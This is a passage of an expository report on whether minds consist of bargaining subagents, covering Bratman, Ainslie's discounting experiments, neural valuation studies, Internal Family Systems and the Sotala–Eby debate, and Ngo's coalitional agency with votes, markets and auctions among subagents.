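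Bratman's other argument starts from the usefulness of plans. People have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others, so their plans are of little use unless they resist revision. This creates a presumption in favour of an existing policy, but a clear present preference for something else normally overrides it. Following the policy regardless would be "policy worship". Bratman thinks that in cases of temptation, anticipated regret restores the case for the policy. The diner knows that they will regret a second glass and be glad if they refuse it, and someone who plans for the future normally identifies with how they will see things then.

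Without the condition about regret, the theory would favour earlier decisions too strongly. A woman may resolve to give birth without an epidural and then ask for one during labour. Her new preference could well reflect her values better than her resolution did. If she won't regret the epidural, Bratman's second argument gives her no reason to refuse it.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a difficulty for a similar view, and the difficulty also applies to regret. If the diner cared enough about how they will see the choice tomorrow, their present preferences would already reflect it. Bratman can answer that a preference formed in the middle of dinner may not reflect everything the diner cares about. That answer would rely less on the special role of plans and more on the ordinary idea that temptation distorts people's judgement of what they want.

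Bratman (2017) adds in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that almost everything we do intentionally is part of some longer activity that we have partly planned. The woman at her desk wants to write this paragraph because she means to finish the report by noon. If we divide her into momentary selves, each takes over a task that makes sense only as part of a plan none of them could carry out alone. That is a reason to regard the persisting person as the agent, and each momentary self as a state of that agent.

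Ainslie and Bratman should disagree about a temptation that will never recur. Suppose that a man who hardly ever drinks decides to have only one glass at his sister's wedding, because he has to give a speech. He won't face similar choices later, so this one can't set a precedent for them. Bratman can say that the man keeps to his plan because he would regret slurring his words. Ainslie could answer that the man sees the second glass as a test of his character. Ainslie may be right, but if any choice can count as a test of character, researchers would have to find out what the man thought was at stake before seeing whether he drank.

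### One choice, several rewards

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that bundling choices, or combining them into a series, should make people and animals more patient. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested this on eight rats. One lever gave a rat between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution at once, depending on the session, and another gave it 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press produced a single reward, while in others it produced the same reward three times, at six-second intervals, before the rat could choose again.

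The rats chose the larger, later reward more often when rewards came in bundles of three. The difference was clearest when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, where neither lever was strongly preferable. With a k of 1 per second, for example, the formula predicts that a rat should be indifferent between the levers when the immediate amount is 37.5 microlitres for single rewards and about 51 for bundles of three.

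Once a rat presses a lever in this experiment, it gets all three rewards, whatever it might prefer six seconds later, so it has no later choice to predict and no later self to bargain with. The result supports Ainslie's claim that the values of delayed rewards add up, but not his claim that something like a bargain protects the series from exceptions.

Kirby and Guastello (2001) came closer to testing the bargain. They gave people a series of choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2010) did the same with cigarette smokers. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a review, describes three groups in both experiments. The first group chose freely each time. The second had to make one choice for the whole series. The third chose freely each time, but the experimenters suggested to them beforehand that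 their first choice would usually predict their later ones. According to the review, discounting fell in the group that received the suggestion and fell further in the group that had to make one choice for the whole series.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, are more cautious about the evidence for the suggestion. In Kirby and Guastello's research, the suggestion significantly increased patience about food, but its effect on choices about money did not reach statistical significance. It did significantly affect the smokers' choices about money.

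The suggestion leaves people free to make an exception, so its effect is better evidence for recursive self-prediction than the rats' behaviour. But the experimenters supplied the prediction, and people may not make it without prompting. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) had two hundred adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart, and asked them beforehand how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. The participants showed little awareness that their behaviour on the first occasion would help them predict their behaviour on the second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not think of their intentions as resolutions.

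Some psychologists propose that seeing today's choice as one of a series can also have the opposite effect and reduce self-control. Someone deciding between a healthy breakfast and a tastier one may choose the tasty one because they can eat healthily later in the week. The woman at her desk does the same if she plans to browse tonight and write next week, a plan worth 39.09 to her. Hyperbolic discounting allows for both effects, depending on whether people think an exception today makes further exceptions more likely.

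Stein and Madden tested how accurately summed value predicts people's choices. They asked 252 adults online to choose between two hypothetical sums, 500 dollars paid starting now or 1,000 dollars paid starting after a delay. The money came in one, three or nine instalments, and they kept the totals the same because people discount larger sums less steeply. They used a series of questions to find how long the 1,000 dollars had to be delayed before each person valued the two options about equally. The middle column shows the discount formula's predictions for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

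| Instalments | Delay the formula predicts | Average delay in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | 266 days |
| 3 | about 407 days | 443 days |
| 9 | about 650 days | 715 days |

On average, the formula predicted delays well, and the differences between predicted and observed delays were not statistically significant. But individuals varied so much that the predictions failed a stricter test of whether the two were equivalent. For three instalments, the standard deviation of the errors corresponded to a factor of about seven. Some of this variation may come from the coarse measuring procedure, which allowed only 32 possible delays.

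The formula treats losses the same way as gains. With a k of 0.003 per day, losing 900 dollars in a year feels slightly less bad than losing 450 now. If the person will lose the money in three yearly instalments, the larger loss feels worse, so they should choose to lose less and start sooner. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that bundling increased the weight 302 smokers gave to both delayed gains and delayed losses, but more so for losses. The researchers had set each smoker's delays according to how steeply that person discounted, so a simple difference in impatience is unlikely to explain the larger effect on losses. Something besides adding up discounted values must affect how people respond to a series.

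That something need not be bargaining. Stein and Madden point out that they bundled the consequences of a single choice, whereas a diet consists of many separate choices. To find evidence of a bargain, an experimenter would have to leave later choices free, vary how clearly an exception differs from them, and see whether a vague excuse weakens later restraint more than a clear one. Even then, a single planner who learned from her own lapses could produce the same result.

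### One value signal or two?

The case for inner agents that exist at the same time would be stronger if impulsive and patient choices came from separate systems in the brain. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) seemed to find such systems in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*. They scanned people choosing between gift vouchers available at different times, from the same day to six weeks later. Areas including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one of the vouchers was available that day, while areas including the lateral prefrontal cortex were active whatever the delays. This second group was relatively more active when people chose the later voucher over an immediate one.

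McClure and colleagues connected these results to an economic model that produces reversals without a hyperbolic curve. In a simplified version, a person counts every delayed reward at half its value. She prefers 30 now to 50 next month, because 50 counts as only 25. But she prefers 50 in two months to 30 next month, because these count as 25 and 15. On their interpretation, one system gives extra weight to immediate rewards, while the other values all rewards more evenly.

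People also usually value an immediate reward more than a delayed one, so an area that responded to value in general would be more active when an immediate reward was on offer. Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value during Intertemporal Choice*, separated these possibilities by always offering 20 dollars now as one option and changing only the amount and delay of the other. An area that responded only to immediate rewards should not have responded to these changes, but activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the delayed reward, estimated from each person's choices. The activity also reflected differences between people in how much they discounted delayed rewards. For example, 40 dollars in 100 days is worth 20 dollars now to someone with a k of 0.01 per day, but only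 10 to someone with a k of 0.03.

In a later experiment (2010), Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these areas did not depend on whether an immediate reward was present, and that people did not necessarily reverse their preferences when both rewards were delayed further. People seemed to discount rewards relative to the soonest one available, whenever that was. If the woman did this, she would compare 30 with 25 even a week ahead, and would plan to browse. Her earlier and later selves would then agree and have nothing to bargain about. This cannot be true of every choice, because people often plan to resist temptations that later overcome them, but it may be true of many choices about money in a laboratory.

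These results count against the idea of a system that values only immediate rewards. *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021) notes that all 26 of Ainslie's commentators assumed that people compare options in a common currency of reward. That shows how widely researchers share the assumption, but not that it is true.

A narrower disagreement is about how the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobes that is active when people resist temptation, affects choice. When Figner and colleagues (2010) disrupted it with magnetic pulses, people chose the sooner reward more often but valued the options as before. This suggests that the area can affect choice without changing value. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), however, found signs that it works by adjusting the value signal. On either view, there is one scale of value and a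 component that helps people act on their longer-term goals.

The International Brain Laboratory's 2025 recordings from mice do not settle how many systems value delayed rewards, because the mice were not choosing between early and late rewards. Even if there are two valuation systems, they need not be two agents. One could add weight to anything available now and the other to larger rewards, and the basal ganglia could select an action from the total without either system planning.

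### Overriding a temptation or outweighing it

People might resist temptation because one system restrains another, or because a single process weighs everything together. Stillman, Medvedev and Ferguson (2017), in *Resisting Temptation*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by tracking people's hands as they moved a mouse from the bottom of a screen to one of two options in the upper corners, such as a healthy food and an unhealthy one. A sudden override should produce a path that heads for the unhealthy food and then turns sharply, while continuous weighing should produce a smooth curve, because the temptation exerts a steady pull that gradually loses out.

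When people chose the option that served their long-term goal, their paths curved smoothly towards the temptation. People with better self-control took more direct paths, so the temptation seems to have attracted them less. This is evidence against an inner guardian who steps in once an impulse is already dominant.

A smooth mouse path is weaker evidence against an override that happens early. Someone who rejects the cake before moving the mouse will leave no sharp turn on the screen. Harris, Hare and Rangel (2013) recorded electrical activity from the scalp during choices about tempting food, and found that attention to the options changed first and the value signal changed afterwards, both within half a second. Two steps this fast could easily produce one smooth hand movement. Researchers also have to examine single movements, because a mixture of straight and sharply bent paths gives a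 smooth average curve.

Mouse-tracking tells us more about suppression than about resolve, because a firm rule may prevent the struggle from starting. Dar and colleagues (2005) found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath felt no urge to smoke that day, though they had strong urges on other days. Ainslie takes this to be what a fully credible bargain feels like. He suggests scanning people while they face the same temptation on days when such a rule applies and days when it doesn't. If resolve reduces the need for suppression, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex should be less active when the rule applies. Orthodox Jews would not enter a scanner on the Sabbath, but Catholics who give up meat on Fridays could. Less activity on Fridays would suggest that they were not fighting the temptation. But Bratman would expect the same of anyone with a settled policy, and his explanation requires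 only one agent.

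## Are the parts in Internal Family Systems agents or learned reactions?

Each of Ainslie's bargainers is the whole person at a different time, whereas clients in Internal Family Systems therapy (IFS) bargain with "parts" of themselves that exist at the same time. The therapist Richard Schwartz adapted the method from family therapy, in which family members meet in one room and have to compromise. EBSCO's reference article *Internal Family Systems Model (IFS)* dates the method to the 1990s and lists three main types of part.

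*Exiles* carry painful memories and feelings. Clients often picture them as younger versions of themselves, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *internal family systems therapy*. *Managers* try to keep the person out of any situation that would upset an exile. *Firefighters* react once an exile is upset. They do whatever stops the pain soonest, such as drinking or binge eating, even if it makes things worse later.

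Suppose a teacher once mocked an essay by the woman who should be writing her report. An IFS therapist might say that an exile still carries the shame, that a manager nags her to write so that nobody can mock her again, and that a firefighter opens the news site when the nagging revives the shame. The browsing delays the report, so the manager nags her more. Sotala has described his own compulsive computer gaming as this kind of loop.

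IFS therapists also believe that everyone has a calm, curious and compassionate *Self* underneath the parts. To reach it, a client has to "unblend", which means treating a feeling as something that comes from a part. If the woman is annoyed with her nagging manager, the annoyance counts as another part, and she asks it to step aside. When she finds nothing left to unblend from, she asks the manager what it fears would happen if it stopped nagging. With its permission, she listens to the exile. Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model* describes the last steps, in which the client retrieves the exile from the past situation and guides it to release its burdens, after which the protecting part can take on a milder role.

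The homunculus problem is most obvious with the Self. In IFS, the Self listens patiently, understands what each part fears and settles disputes, like a good therapist, but the theory does not explain how. Sotala was at first more sceptical of the Self than of anything else in IFS. He now thinks that "being in Self" is a state of the whole system in which no subagent has outsized influence, and that people are calm and curious by default when nothing in them signals danger. This account removes one inner agent, but the ordinary abilities that people use to listen and judge still need explaining.

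Schwartz considers having parts normal, not a disorder. In his experience, therapy works better when therapists treat parts as independent beings, but he reports in his textbook that many therapists treat them as metaphors and that this works too.

### A robot that is afraid of stoves

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala designs an imaginary robot to show that ordinary machine learning could produce something like exiles, managers and firefighters. He does not claim that the details match the human brain.

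A robot that learned only by trial and error would eventually stop touching hot stoves, but it might destroy itself first. Sotala therefore adds three kinds of learner. When the robot's sensors register damage, a *fear model* stores the situation and the moments that led up to it, and learns to estimate how likely a new situation is to end the same way. A manager learns which actions tend to trigger the fear model and blocks them in advance. A firefighter takes over once the fear model has been triggered, and learns what turns it off. The stored memory is the robot's exile. Sotala thinks that minds isolate such memories to avoid forgetting a danger, whereas Schwartz thinks that parts split off to protect the Self from damage.

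The learners compete for a workspace that holds only one thing at a time, such as an image, an emotion or an intention. At each step, every learner votes for something to fill it, and the robot picks one of the proposals at random, with chances in proportion to their votes. The robot carries out an intention only if the intention stays in the workspace for several steps.

This last rule gives managers a lot of power. Suppose an intention has to win three draws in a row, and making breakfast has 8 of the 10 votes. Its chance of winning any three draws is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If a manager casts 6 votes for thinking about the weather, breakfast has 8 votes out of 16, and its chance falls to 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The manager has prevented most breakfasts without putting the stove into the workspace. The robot also has a narrator, which has access only to the workspace and describes everything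 the robot does as the acts of a single character, so it can record only that the robot is forgetful.

Firefighters go wrong differently because they learn to silence the alarm, which isn't the same as getting out of danger. Sotala imagines the robot fleeing from the stove and gazing at pictures of beautiful naked robots, which engross it enough to drive out the fear. A second alarm, about wasting time, then triggers a second firefighter, which makes the robot gaze even harder. This is much like the woman's morning, and none of the robot's learners has to understand anything about breakfast or deadlines, so they are agents only in the weak sense.

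### "Safety" sides with "cook"

Sotala later used a smaller example to show how such learners might form alliances. A robot can make cookies, poke its finger at a hot stove, or daydream. A subagent called "cook" votes for cookies and one called "masochist" votes for the stove. A third, "safety", has the sole goal of avoiding the stove, so at first it votes for cookies or daydreaming at random. Sotala says a vote for cookies keeps the robot off the stove more reliably than a vote for daydreaming, because "cook" also votes for cookies.

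Whether he is right depends on how the robot counts votes. The table gives the chance that the robot touches the stove if each subagent has one vote.

| "Safety" votes for | One draw decides | An option must win three draws in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Daydreaming | 33% | 33% |
| Cookies | 33% | 15% |

If a single draw decides, "masochist" has a one-in-three chance of winning however "safety" votes, so "safety" gains nothing by siding with "cook". If an option has to win three draws in a row, two votes for the same option are worth much more than two votes for different options. The robot then gets burned less often when "safety" votes for cookies, which strengthens the tendency of "safety" to vote for them until it does so every time.

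We can describe this by saying that "safety" has allied with "cook" because it believes doing so will prevent burns. Sotala grants that the purely mechanical explanation leads to the same predictions, but he prefers to talk of alliances because people find that easier to reason with. He thinks such talk would be even more useful if the subagents could predict one another. He compares them to members of a parliament, whose deals we have to understand to forecast how it will vote.

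However, "safety" and "cook" are not bargaining, because neither responds to what the other would do. "Cook" gives nothing up and would vote the same way if "safety" did not exist. If the robot ran out of flour and "cook" stopped voting for cookies, "safety" would keep voting for them until enough burns had weakened the habit, whereas a politician would drop an ally who stopped turning up to vote. The example does show that learners can look like allies when each has only been adjusting to its own rewards.

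### Eby's objection

PJ Eby, who coaches people in changing their emotional reactions, argued with Sotala about this online in 2019. His main complaint was that splitting one agent into several does not reduce agency to anything simpler. He thought he could describe the same behaviour without parts.

Some experiences are so painful that people never want to relive them, even in thought. Anything that keeps these experiences out of mind brings relief and so becomes a habit, as when the boy learned to turn away from angry thoughts. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. People may learn to distract themselves, deny the experience, or strive to be so perfect that nobody will ever reject them. In IFS terms, the painful experience is an exile, the distraction is a firefighter, and the perfectionism is a manager. Browsing can become a habit for the woman at her desk simply because it takes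 her mind off the shame.

Sotala objected that we wouldn't expect reinforcement alone to make someone dread losing other people's respect and yet keep doing things that lose it. This conflict is typical in IFS, where managers fear the loss of control that firefighters cause. Eby answered that reinforcement doesn't make anyone consistent. Relief affects behavior more than disgrace does because it comes sooner. People also learn from their parents to scold themselves, and the scolding can become a habit that doesn't change what they do. Eby is more convincing here, because a steep preference for immediate rewards is enough to produce such conflicts, as Ainslie's discount curve shows, and rats have this preference too.

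Sotala also pointed out that his urge to play a game could persist overnight, when he had no pain left to escape and playing would only cause more. To him, this looked like a part that had got stuck. Eby replied that an activity that has often brought relief becomes rewarding in itself. Both explanations fit, but neither man could predict how long such an urge should last, so the example doesn't favour either explanation.

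Eby argued that his account also needs fewer entities. If a person has 10 painful subjects and 4 ways of avoiding pain, and IFS needs a part for every combination, it needs 40 parts. Eby needs 10 learned triggers and 4 built-in kinds of response, which he compares to muscles, for a total of 14. But this assumes that the person uses every response for every subject. If each subject sets off only one response, IFS needs only 10 parts, fewer than Eby's 14. The number of entities matters less than what each must be able to do. A part in IFS has to be able to explain its fears and accept an offer, whereas one of Eby's "muscles" can signal distress or punish but can never learn to do anything else.

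### Is "agent" only another word for a set of rules?

Sotala answered that a part can be described as both an agent and a learned reaction. Described as an agent, a manager scans the surroundings for threats and acts when it notices one. In Sotala's view, the learned reaction explains how this works: the brain keeps a record of cues that came before something bad, together with a response, and produces the response when it detects the cues.

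Eby thought that describing a set of rules as an agent makes predictions worse. If we believe that a thermostat wants the house to be warm, we will be puzzled when someone puts a hot teapot under it and the heating goes off. Sotala could reply that the thermostat now falsely "believes" that the house is warm, which would predict its behaviour correctly. But a person who wanted a warm house would notice the teapot and move it. The word "wants" leads us to expect such resourcefulness, and a thermostat has none. In this report's terms, Sotala was defending the idea that parts are agents in the weak sense, while Eby was attacking the idea that they are agents in the strong sense.

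Someone then asked Eby what would be different if IFS were literally true. He said that the parts would change tactics intelligently when their old ones stopped working. He added that therapies that work on units smaller than parts should also fail, and that they don't. This second argument is weak, because changing a single memory could also change an agent that relied on it.

Changing tactics is a better test, and one of Sotala's own examples does badly on it. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a man called Eric who learned as a child that disagreeing with anyone was dangerous, so one protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he takes on far too much. His mind responds by adding a second protector, which keeps him away from people who might ask for something, while the first never learns to refuse the less important requests. When that isn't enough, his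 mind adds a third, which makes him exhausted and depressed and so gives him a socially acceptable excuse. Each protector keeps doing one thing, as a learned reaction would. Any cunning here belongs to the process that adds protectors, not to any one of them.

Eby's test is not conclusive in either direction. Whole people often stick to tactics that have stopped working, and nobody doubts that they are agents. And if the woman found a way around a site blocker, the plan could be her own and not a firefighter's. (How researchers could interfere with a component to tell these apart is a question for later.)

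Sotala and Eby ended up closer than they had started. Sotala agreed that dividing a mind into subpersonalities does not reduce it to simpler mechanisms, and that taking the subpersonalities too literally leads people away from better models. He admitted that he had slightly misled himself by writing as if subagents did their own learning, and said he might rename his series on "multiagent minds" if he found an equally catchy name. He still thought IFS was better than imagining the mind as a unified whole. Eby said he was not against IFS as a therapy. He accepted that talking about parts could help people with severe trauma, or serve as a first step for people who would later stop doing so, and that IFS does not claim each part is as complex as a whole person. Three years later, in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, Sotala (2022) called the model more than a metaphor but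 less literal than IFS books suggest. He thinks the brain really contains subroutines "doing their own thing". Eby's learned reactions would also fit that description.

### When a part answers

People who practise IFS often say that their parts answer questions. One participant in the 2019 discussion had received startling, true answers in English, and said this felt quite different from questioning an invented character. Eby replied that people can get surprising answers without parts. When someone asks him a question, he sometimes hears himself give an answer he didn't know he had. If a part's answer is true, the information must have been somewhere in the person's mind, but it need not have belonged to a separate agent.

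IFS parts can usefully be compared to characters in live-action role-playing games. *larping and ifs* (nelhage, 2024) describes two ways of playing such a character. Some players, including nelhage, work out what the character would do. Others seem to let the character take over much of their decision-making and emotion. A character of the second kind could plan, take offence and refuse an offer, using the player's mind. If IFS parts are like this, each may be as resourceful as the client, but the client still has only one planner, which produces the behaviour of every part.

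Therapists disagree about what happens in an IFS session. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote in his *Book Review* of Robert Falconer's *The Others Within Us* that a client in something like a trance might hear a snake called Sabby explain that she has been protecting the client from heartbreak. Some therapists objected, and Alexander printed their replies in *What Is Going On In IFS?*. One never uses trance and thinks it makes clients too suggestible. Another compared IFS to a mix of roughly 80% Focusing, a technique of putting words to vague bodily feelings, and 20% role-playing. This therapist knew a man who visits his former exiles every day as if they were neighbours. The man's friend feels more like a ball of clay, from which he pinches off a part when he needs one and rolls it back in afterwards.

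When Alexander tries IFS, he feels that he is making it up. He has to grab the first thing that comes to mind, which is surprisingly often a tiger. One of the therapists suggested that people differ in how much of their own thinking they can observe. Asked about the part that makes them procrastinate, one person sees an evil imp appear fully formed, while another notices himself looking for an image of something sneaky and settling on an imp. If this is right, the imp seems independent to the first person because they didn't notice themselves searching for it. Sotala's parts feel more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire" than like people, and he finds that IFS works very well for him. So the therapy doesn't depend on vivid characters, and the fact that some people see them is poor evidence that parts are agents.

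Reports from many clients are not much better evidence than reports from one. Schwartz says that his clients taught him much of the theory and made him give up several of his own ideas, which suggests that he did not simply impose it on them. But Falconer's clients also report meeting demons, and Falconer believes the demons are real. Alexander remarks that a therapist whose patient pictured a trauma as a giant cockroach would not treat the cockroach as real. Anyone who accepts parts because clients report meeting them, but rejects demons, needs a further reason for treating the two differently.

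The narrator in Sotala's robot has access only to the workspace and describes a single robot, although the robot contains several learners. If brains are like this, whether a person feels like one agent or several is no evidence of whether they have subagents. Sotala suggests that the narrator switches to describing parts when a person's behaviour is too conflicted to describe as that of one self, and that it may use the same mechanisms we use to understand other people.

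### A decider in the brain's picture of itself

In *The Active Self*, Byrnes explains in more detail why a part might feel like someone. He starts with how we recognize that others want things. We can't predict exactly how a friend will move her arm as she reaches for a cup, but we can predict that she will end up drinking the coffee. When unpredictable steps reliably lead to the same result, we see something that wants that result. Byrnes thinks that toddlers notice this pattern in their own minds. An attractive idea comes up, followed by plans they could not have predicted, and they often get what the idea was about. The brain models this pattern as an entity inside that wants things. This is the inner decider, which Byrnes now calls the Active Self.

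On this view, the feeling that some wishes come from outside oneself is part of the same model. If the woman has been planning how to stay off news sites and opens one anyway, the Active Self cannot have wanted to, so she experiences an "urge". According to Byrnes, both the plan and the urge come from her brain in the same way. People sometimes treat such an urge as an agent, as when someone says that their OCD is telling them to buy squirrel repellent. An IFS therapist who asks which part wants to browse encourages the woman to treat her urge this way deliberately.

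This would explain why she finds a firefighter when she looks for one, even if her brain contains nothing of the sort. But her brain might still contain subagents. A brain could have more or fewer planners than it pictures itself as having, so if Byrnes is right, we can't learn how many it has from its picture of itself.

In *Practically-A-Book Review*, Alexander discusses how Byrnes applies this to trance. Some drawings of a staircase flip between looking right side up and upside down, and Byrnes thinks the sense of being in control can flip in a similar way. A person under hypnosis begins by believing that hypnosis might work, then relaxes and stops doing anything obviously voluntary. The hypnotist says that the person's eyelids are getting heavy, and after minutes of watching a pendulum, they are. With an expectant audience watching, the hypnotist then orders the person to jump, and the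 person feels strong pressure to obey. The pressure has ordinary social causes, but the simpler explanation is that the hypnotist is in control, and suddenly this feels obviously true.

An IFS session has some of the same features. The client expects to find parts, turns her attention inward, and waits for an answer instead of composing one. When words come to mind, it may seem obvious that a part has spoken. Many therapists would deny that this is a trance, but the explanation doesn't require a trance, only that the client's expectations affect how she interprets thoughts she did not choose.

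Alexander adds that the flip must also affect behaviour. Someone who feels that a hypnotist is making them dance has no reason to be embarrassed, so they are more likely to dance. Similarly, a woman who has come to believe in her firefighter may act more as a firefighter would. Therapists could then see parts become more like people during treatment without having discovered anything that was there before.

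Alexander applies the same idea to dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. People whose moods and behaviour change drastically may come to model themselves as several selves, especially if a therapist suggests it. Phelps goes further, arguing that the disorder consists mainly of changes in how people speak, which other people's reactions reinforce. Researchers who trace the disorder to trauma point instead to psychobiological differences between its personality states. These would count against the idea that patients are only talking differently. But a frightened person also differs from a calm one in heart rate and brain activity, so such differences don't show that each state has its own planner.

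### What success in therapy would show

In 2019, Sotala found conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence that IFS works, apart from a few pilot studies. There is now more research, including randomised controlled trials. In a 2025 systematic review cited on Wikipedia, Buys calls the method promising, with strong qualitative and emerging quantitative evidence. Wikipedia also cites two therapists, Sharon Deacon and Jonathan Davis, who warn that working with parts can make clients anxious and may not suit people with delusions or schizophrenia.

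Even excellent results from IFS would not show that parts are agents, because Eby and Sotala both expect it to work for reasons that don't depend on parts being agents. They appeal to *memory reconsolidation*, in which the brain can revise what it learned from an event when a person recalls the event and also experiences something that contradicts the lesson. Suppose the woman learned in school that a bad piece of writing leads to unbearable shame. In an IFS session, she remembers the mocking teacher while feeling calm and sympathetic, and finds the memory bearable. On Sotala's account, this contradicts the old lesson and weakens it. The second edition of Schwartz's textbook also mentions reconsolidation as a possible explanation.

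Eby tries to change such memories directly. He once traced a nagging thought that he ought to be doing something to a memory of his mother shouting at him for being too relaxed about an important task. He then imagined her telling him to work on it for an hour a day before dinner and to show her what he had done. He reports that his attitude to long projects changed immediately, even though he had not spoken to a part. He thinks that IFS gets the same results less directly. Sotala disagrees because he has found IFS easier to learn than competing methods and useful for more kinds of problem. Both rely on their own experience and that of people they have worked with, which isn't enough to establish whether one method is faster.

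A trial could compare the two by giving both groups the same memories to work on and the same amount of sympathetic attention, but mentioning parts to only one group. Sotala once tried something similar on himself by thinking of a mild anxiety as a subsystem instead of a part. This may have made unblending slightly easier, though he attributed the effect mostly to novelty. If the group that talked to parts recovered faster in a proper trial, therapists would have a good reason to keep talking to parts. That result wouldn't show that parts are agents, because people might just find it easier to be kind to a frightened child than to a habit.

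## Could every intelligent agent be a coalition of smaller agents?

Internal Family Systems is a theory of human beings, but in 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed a similar picture of every intelligent agent, including companies, countries and artificial intelligences. In his theory of *coalitional agency*, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, each subagent consists of smaller ones, and so on. He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that holds at every level. Ngo prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because the layers of a hierarchy may all work differently, whereas coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as a country divides into provinces.

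Ngo, writing as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, credits Minsky with an earlier version of the coalition idea, in which subagents form out of rules of thumb and smaller subagents and become more goal-directed at each level up. Ngo adds strategy to this picture, arguing that the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways of avoiding or winning such conflicts. But a goal that learns and develops strategies is already an agent. In the GPR model, by contrast, browsing can lose to writing every day without the browsing channel learning anything about writing.

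### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Economists usually model a rational agent as an *expected utility maximiser*. Such an agent has one fixed scale of value, called a utility function, and picks the action with the highest average value given its probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what happens when agents of this kind form a group that is also an expected utility maximiser. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

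U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Ngo thinks this makes merging unattractive. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and the value each gets is proportional to their number of cakes. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, giving Alice *n* cakes is worth 0.6*n* + 0.4(10 − *n*), or 4 + 0.2*n*, to the group, so it gives her all ten. With the weights reversed, Bob gets them all. With equal weights, every division is worth 5, and the smallest bribe could persuade the group to give everything to one of them. So no choice of weights makes the group prefer five cakes each.

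They could toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected utility maximiser values a toss at the average of its two results and so can't prefer it to both. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, thinks that a rational group may prefer the toss because it is fair, so he rejects the axiom of *independence*. This axiom says that mixing two options with the same chance of a third should not change which of the two we prefer. Suppose there is one cake, and the group does not mind who gets it. Independence then implies that a coin toss is no better than giving the cake to Bob. Garrabrant would multiply the members' expected shares instead of adding them, so giving the cake to Bob scores 0 × 1 = 0, and the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

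A fair toss still gives the loser a motive to back out. Alice and Bob also have to find out what the other wants by asking, and either of them could lie. Ngo concludes that agents who cannot guarantee each other's honesty will look for an *incentive-compatible* procedure, meaning one that each of them does best by following. His example is a familiar way of dividing a single cake, in which Alice cuts and Bob chooses. She can make sure of half by cutting evenly, and she doesn't have to trust him. (Even this procedure is not proof against strategy. If Alice knows that Bob loves icing and she doesn't care about it, she can offer him a small piece with all the icing and keep the rest.)

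Ngo expects agents to bargain over decision procedures rather than outcomes, because nobody can foresee every choice the group will face. The agents might give each member one type of decision, let a random member decide, or hold a vote. The disadvantage is that a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit's proposal for a theory of agents made of agents, rules out theories in which agents vote and produce only a contract, since a contract is not an agent.

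### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, to give the whole its own beliefs and goals. The theory describes the brain as a stack of layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below. When a prediction fails, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true. Some predictions are so hard to revise that acting is easier, and these serve as goals. For example, someone who firmly predicts being warm will put on a jumper.

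In this setting, Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. It may be as small as someone's beliefs and wishes about one object or as large as an ideology, depending on how much consistency we demand. A cluster can be consistent without being able to plan, as with Carlos's hopeful beliefs about his driving test. Ngo still worries that the clusters will act strategically, because the standard way to combine their predictions is a weighted average that favors confident ones, so a cluster could gain influence by exaggerating its confidence.

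He proposes a prediction market instead. Suppose a share that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow costs 0.6. A subagent that thinks rain is 80 per cent likely expects to gain 0.2 by buying one, and its purchase pushes the price up. Now suppose a share that pays 1 if it stays dry costs 0.5. A subagent can sell one of each for 1.1 and pay out only 1 whatever the weather. Trades like this push the prices towards consistency. Garrabrant developed a formal model of such a market. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo explains that its probabilities obey the laws of probability in the limit but may be inconsistent after a limited amount of computation.

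A market suits predictions better than plans, because a plan usually fails unless one subagent controls every step. Ngo would therefore auction control to the subagents, as in a framework that Abram Demski helped develop. The winner pays its bid, carries out its plan and collects the reward, so a browsing subagent that expects a reward of 30 would expect to lose 5 by bidding 35. One commenter objected that a subagent might overbid anyway, to mislead the others and gain more later.

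Subagents can also disagree about what is worth having, and no later observation will show which of them was right. Ngo would have them vote by random ballot, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose a writing subagent and a browsing subagent have one vote each and value the options like this:

| Option | Value to the writing subagent | Value to the browsing subagent |
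|---|---|---|
| Write all morning | 10 | 0 |
| Write until eleven, then browse | 6 | 6 |
| Browse all morning | 0 | 10 |

Each subagent can expect 5 if both vote for their favourites, and gets 6 if both vote for the compromise. But if one promises to vote for the compromise and then votes for its favourite, it can expect 8 and the other only 3. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, like Ainslie's successive selves, but they exist at the same time and can respond to each other, so this would be internal bargaining in the full sense.

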